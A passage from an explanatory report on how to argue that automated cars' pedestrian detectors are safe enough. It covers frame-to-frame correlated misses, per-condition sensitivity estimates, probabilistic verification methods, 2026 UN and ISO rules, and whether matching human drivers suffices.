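- The choice of model and training process leads to a detector that meets its requirements.
- The training data are sufficient.
- The test data are sufficient.
- The results on the test data are sufficient evidence of performance.

A developer who sets the required level at the human miss rate still has to defend all six claims. The claim about the whole car is especially difficult to defend, because a miss rate per frame doesn't determine how often the car hits someone.

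### Ten chances to see a pedestrian

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 26 m ahead. Braking hard at 8 m/s², the car needs about 12 m to stop. It covers the other 14 m in one second, so a detector running at ten frames a second has ten frames in which to find the pedestrian. The detector misses pedestrians in 1% of frames, and a single detection triggers the brakes.

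If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten frames is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. All the world's cars could drive for billions of years without such a failure. If a pedestrian missed in one frame is missed in all ten, the chance is one in 100. The car would then fail once in a million km, a thousand times as often as the safety case allows.

Real detectors fall somewhere between missing each frame independently and missing all ten frames whenever they miss the first. In a simple model, the chance of missing the first frame is 0.01 and each miss is followed by another with probability q, so the chance of missing all ten frames is 0.01 × q⁹.

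| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | All ten frames missed | Meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 frame | 1 in 10²⁰ | Yes |
| 25% | 1.3 frames | 1 in 26 million | Yes |
| 50% | 2 frames | 1 in 51,000 | No |
| 90% | 10 frames | 1 in 260 | No |
| 100% | The whole encounter | 1 in 100 | No |

The detector has 99% sensitivity per frame in every row, but it meets the requirement only if q is below about 46%. A test set of unrelated photographs can't show which row applies, because it contains only one frame of each pedestrian.

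A few pedestrians who are hard to detect can also make the car fail the requirement. Suppose the detector never detects one pedestrian in 1,000, perhaps because of a reflective jacket, and all its other misses are isolated. The persistent misses are a tenth of the total, but they make the car fail in one encounter in 1,000, which is 100 times too often. Eliminating every isolated miss would raise sensitivity from 99% to 99.9%, but the car would hit just as many people.

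The same problem affects comparisons with people. Someone who sees a single frame for a fraction of a second may well miss more pedestrians than the detector. But a driver who watches the road for a full second can look again, and probably won't make the same mistake ten times in a row.

### Distance, duration and consequence

The number of chances to detect a pedestrian depends on the distance. If the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, the car must start braking within 3 m, which gives the detector only two frames. Even if misses are independent, the detector would miss both frames once in 10,000 encounters, ten times too often. If the pedestrian is standing in the road 100 m ahead, the detector has about 63 frames and could miss the first 50 without causing a collision. Average accuracy gives a harmless miss at 100 m the same weight as a dangerous one at 15 m.

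The consequence of missed detections depends on how long they last. If the detector finds the pedestrian one frame too late to stop, the car hits them at about 17 km/h. The speed rises to about 29 km/h if it is three frames late, and to 50 km/h if it never finds them. The Uber crash in Tempe showed that early detection isn't enough if the software keeps discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions.

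False alarms need a similar analysis. Requiring two consecutive detections before braking would filter out most false alarms that last a single frame, but not those caused by a picture of a person on the back of a van. It would also use up one of the ten frames. Engineers need to know how long both kinds of error last to choose sensibly between these rules.

A useful requirement would therefore cover whole encounters. It might require that, when a pedestrian steps out 26 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the detector finds them within one second in all but one encounter in 100,000. To check this, testers need video sequences with the distance and speed recorded for each.

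### What a good test score leaves open

Burton and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary tests with partly hidden pedestrians would reveal a pedestrian detector's weaknesses. They trained a small detector on CityPersons, a collection of street photographs, and picked out ten of its feature maps (intermediate outputs of the network) that responded mainly to the lower half of the body. Then they covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich.

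Each of these maps was active for 80% to 85% of pedestrians when the whole body was visible, but only 5% to 25% when the lower half was covered. This drop is unsurprising, since the researchers had chosen the maps for their response to the lower half. Nor does it show that the detector missed the covered pedestrians. In the paper's example, it still found a woman whose lower half was hidden. The experiment is more useful for designing tests. If a detector depends heavily on legs, testers should include many pedestrians behind parked cars, because a general test set may have only a few.

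Burton and colleagues conclude that existing ways of evaluating performance are, on their own, of only limited value for a safety case. Later versions of the argument combine measured failure rates, tests for specific weaknesses, and evidence that the training methods reduced those weaknesses and that monitors catch the remaining errors in use. This combination is stronger than a test score alone because the other evidence can reveal failures that the score misses. But there is no agreed formula for turning this evidence into a single failure probability, so the argument still depends partly on judgement.

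### Estimating each situation separately

A developer can reduce one source of doubt by estimating performance separately for each situation. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operating conditions by features such as weather and time of day, and estimate performance for each combination. They tested a current detector on a public dataset of driving images.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated sensitivity |
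|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

Each row's estimate includes one artificial hit and one artificial miss. This matters only when data are scarce. For example, if a row contains a single truck on a foggy night and the detector missed it, the estimated detection rate is 33% instead of zero.

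Fewer than one person in 1,000 appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, so the detector could have missed all of them without noticeably changing the overall figure. Herd and colleagues also calculate how much of each estimate is based on too little evidence. When they combine the situations again, the overall sensitivity is still 65.3%, but its uncertainty is about 21 times as large as when they pool all the images from the start.

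They treat the foggy images mainly as a case for collecting more data, which seems to understate the detector's weakness. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 5 hits in 22 runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the overall sensitivity. More data would make the estimate more precise, but the weakness is already clear, unless most of the 22 people appeared in the same few photographs.

Carmakers could update such estimates by running a detector in shadow mode, in which it processes the camera images but doesn't control the car. It may be uncertain which conditions the car is driving in. If the estimated probability of fog is 80%, the method counts a miss as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 of a miss in clear weather. Someone still has to find out that the detector missed a person, which is the difficult part on an ordinary road.

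The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. Putting thin mist and dense fog in one category would break this assumption. Smaller categories would help, but would leave even fewer people in each one. The images are also single frames, so they can't show whether misses persist from one frame to the next.

### Combining measured errors with a proof

Engineers can describe a car's braking with equations, but they can't do the same for the scenes its camera will record. Several recent methods therefore measure the detector's errors and calculate how those errors would affect the car's behavior.

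Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, analyse a car approaching a stationary obstacle. They divide the distance into bins and measure how often the detector finds the obstacle in each. They then widen each estimate in two steps:

1. They calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval to allow for limited data. With ten bins, 95% confidence in all the intervals together requires 99.5% confidence in each.
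2. They allow for changes in the detection rate within a bin by fitting a smooth curve to the data and adding the curve's change across the bin to both ends of the interval. In their synthetic example, the detection rate falls from 62% at 30 m to 38% at 40 m, so a bin covering those distances would get about 24 extra percentage points at each end.

A program called a model checker then goes through every possible sequence of detections, misses and braking commands to calculate the lowest and highest probabilities of stopping in time that the intervals allow. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between these limits at the chosen confidence level, as long as the curve doesn't understate how much the detection rate changes within a bin.

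Researchers tested the method in a driving simulator. They built the model from 181,000 judgements the detector made over 500 approaches to a parked car. In another 500 runs, which started 50 m away at 20 m/s, the braking system failed to prevent a crash 330 times. The system was poor, but the method described it correctly, because the calculated limits contained the measured safety rate for every bin width. The limits from an earlier method, which did not use confidence intervals, did not contain that rate for any bin width.

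The proof does not solve the ten-frame problem. The model draws a new detection or miss on every frame, with a probability that depends only on the current state, such as the distance. Even if the interval allowed a miss rate as high as 5%, the model would put the chance of ten straight misses at about one in ten trillion. If misses persist from frame to frame, the true chance could be one in 20. Engineers could include the weather or the previous frame's result in the state, but this would leave less data in each bin. The 181,000 judgements also came from only 500 approaches, so intervals that treat them as independent are probably too narrow.

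*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by treating a whole run as one observation. Its method applies to components that estimate a quantity, such as the car's position. In basic conformal prediction, engineers record one error from each of, say, 99 runs and sort the errors by size. There is then at least a 95% probability that the error on a new run will be no larger than the 95th smallest, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

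A simple approach would set a separate bound for each of the many time steps in a run. For 95% confidence over 100 steps, each bound would need 99.95% confidence, which takes at least 1,999 runs. The resulting bounds are also often too loose to be useful. Geng and colleagues instead divide the car's possible states into regions with different bounds. The bound can then be wide at high speed, where images blur, and narrow elsewhere. An algorithm chooses the regions to keep the bounds tight.

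Reachability analysis then calculates every state the car could reach if the errors stay within these bounds. If none of those states is unsafe, the car is safe on a new run with at least the chosen probability. Errors that persist within a run don't invalidate the result, because the bounds cover the whole run. In tests on a simulated car climbing a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, the method produced much smaller sets of reachable states than bounds that vary only with time did.

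The required confidence is still a problem because a bound that fails on no more than one run in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 recorded runs. The proof connects the detector's errors to the car's movements, but it can't provide evidence about rare errors missing from the data.

The guarantee also holds only if new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A new city, camera or style of jacket could invalidate it even if the mathematics is correct. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure this risk. They collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that error rates there fall within the original model's intervals. The result might be 90% confidence that at least 99% of runs in the new city are safe. This is better justified than reusing the old guarantee,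 but it requires data from the new city, and conditions there may change again after the data are collected.

### What the rules ask for in late 2026

None of the main rules and standards treats matching human performance as sufficient evidence of safety.

| Document | Status | Role of human performance |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | Published in 2022 | One possible basis for a risk limit |
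| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Published in December 2024 | No general pass mark |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | First published in 2020, third edition in 2023 | No general pass mark |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted in June 2026 | Minimum standard, alongside a separate limit on risk |
| EASA guidance on machine learning (aviation) | Second issue in March 2024, formal proposal in November 2025 | No general pass mark |

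ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a person. It calls for manufacturers to set a measurable limit for each hazard, but doesn't specify what that limit should be. ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar reasoning to AI components, including their training data and the safety argument for them. UL 4600 lists what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should address, but the manufacturer has to show that the evidence is sufficient.

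EASA, the European aviation regulator, bases its safety requirements on the consequences of a failure. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, a limit that doesn't depend on how often pilots make the same mistake. In its machine-learning guidance, which covers systems that assist people or work with them, EASA asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and estimate how well performance will carry over to new data.

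The UN rules for automated driving come closest to a human standard, but the draft also required a system to be free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Sidley reports a further requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". A manufacturer therefore can't excuse a dangerous fault just by showing that its car crashes less often than human drivers do on average.

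*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that the manufacturer must make its argument in a safety case, using simulation, track tests and road tests. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must report critical events and submit safety data every year. The rules are also based on the assumption that the software doesn't change its driving behaviour by learning on the road, which at least means that the car on sale is the one described in the safety case.

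Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including Japan and EU members. It takes effect in January 2027, according to the Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The parallel technical regulation is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, and each decides through its own process whether to adopt any of it, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. Guidance on how to apply both documents went to a UN meeting in mid-November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

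The chain of requirements in the pedestrian example doesn't fit end-to-end systems, which use one AI model for everything from perception to driving decisions. Such a system may have no separate detector to which engineers can assign a share of the risk. A developer could still test how often the whole car fails to brake for pedestrians, but finding out why would be harder. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements.

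### How safe people are, and whether that is enough

The German government's ethics commission on automated driving proposed a "positive risk balance" in 2017. Under this principle, automated driving is justified only if it causes less harm than human drivers do. If it meets that condition, some unavoidable risk is acceptable. The human drivers in this comparison include those who are drunk, tired or distracted.

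The standard of a competent and careful driver is stricter because it excludes such drivers. A British proposal for the UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow manufacturers to compare the car with a model of a reference driver or to assess its behaviour directly. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping contains one such model, in which the driver takes about 1.15 seconds to recognise a danger and start braking, then brakes at up to about 7.6 m/s².

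The model is for cars that cut in on a motorway, but it shows how the comparison works for pedestrians. In the example with 26 m to spare, the reference driver would hit the pedestrian at about 23 km/h. An automated car that detects the pedestrian in the first frame stops in time. But if its misses persist, it hits one pedestrian in 100 at full speed, and a competent driver would have braked for that person. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the car does better than the reference driver in a typical run of each scenario, and also how rarely it does much worse.

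In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), Philip Koopman argues that a better average shouldn't be the only test, because it can hide new kinds of harm or a shift of risk onto particular people. Suppose human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars reduce occupant deaths to 20 but raise pedestrian deaths to 40. Total deaths fall by 40%, so the risk balance is positive, but twice as many pedestrians die, and they didn't choose to ride in the cars. The harm could also fall mainly on a smaller group, such as wheelchair users, whose deaths would barely affect the total.

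Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue that the law should hold an automated driver to a duty of care similar to a human driver's in each crash, however safe the fleet is on average. A human driver who runs a red light and injures someone can't use years of safe driving as a defence.

One reply is that people also die while automated cars are delayed. Kalra and Groves of RAND modelled this in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of their scenarios, introducing the cars when they were only 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The argument is about when to introduce the cars, though, and doesn't justify leaving a known fault unfixed. It also requires a reliable estimate that the cars are 10% safer, which for deaths would take billions of miles of driving.

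Human driving already distributes harm unfairly, so another reply is that the present distribution deserves no special protection. This doesn't help the 20 additional pedestrians in the example. A more practical answer is to keep the average as a minimum requirement and add separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable groups. Waymo's injury figures suggest that a fleet can meet such limits, since its estimated reduction is larger for crashes with pedestrians than for injury crashes overall.

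Separate limits work well for groups large enough to appear in the records. Very few crashes will involve wheelchair users, so a fleet could drive for years before its record showed that its detector often missed them. For a group that small, the manufacturer would need to stage encounters on a track and include the results in the safety case before the cars go on sale.
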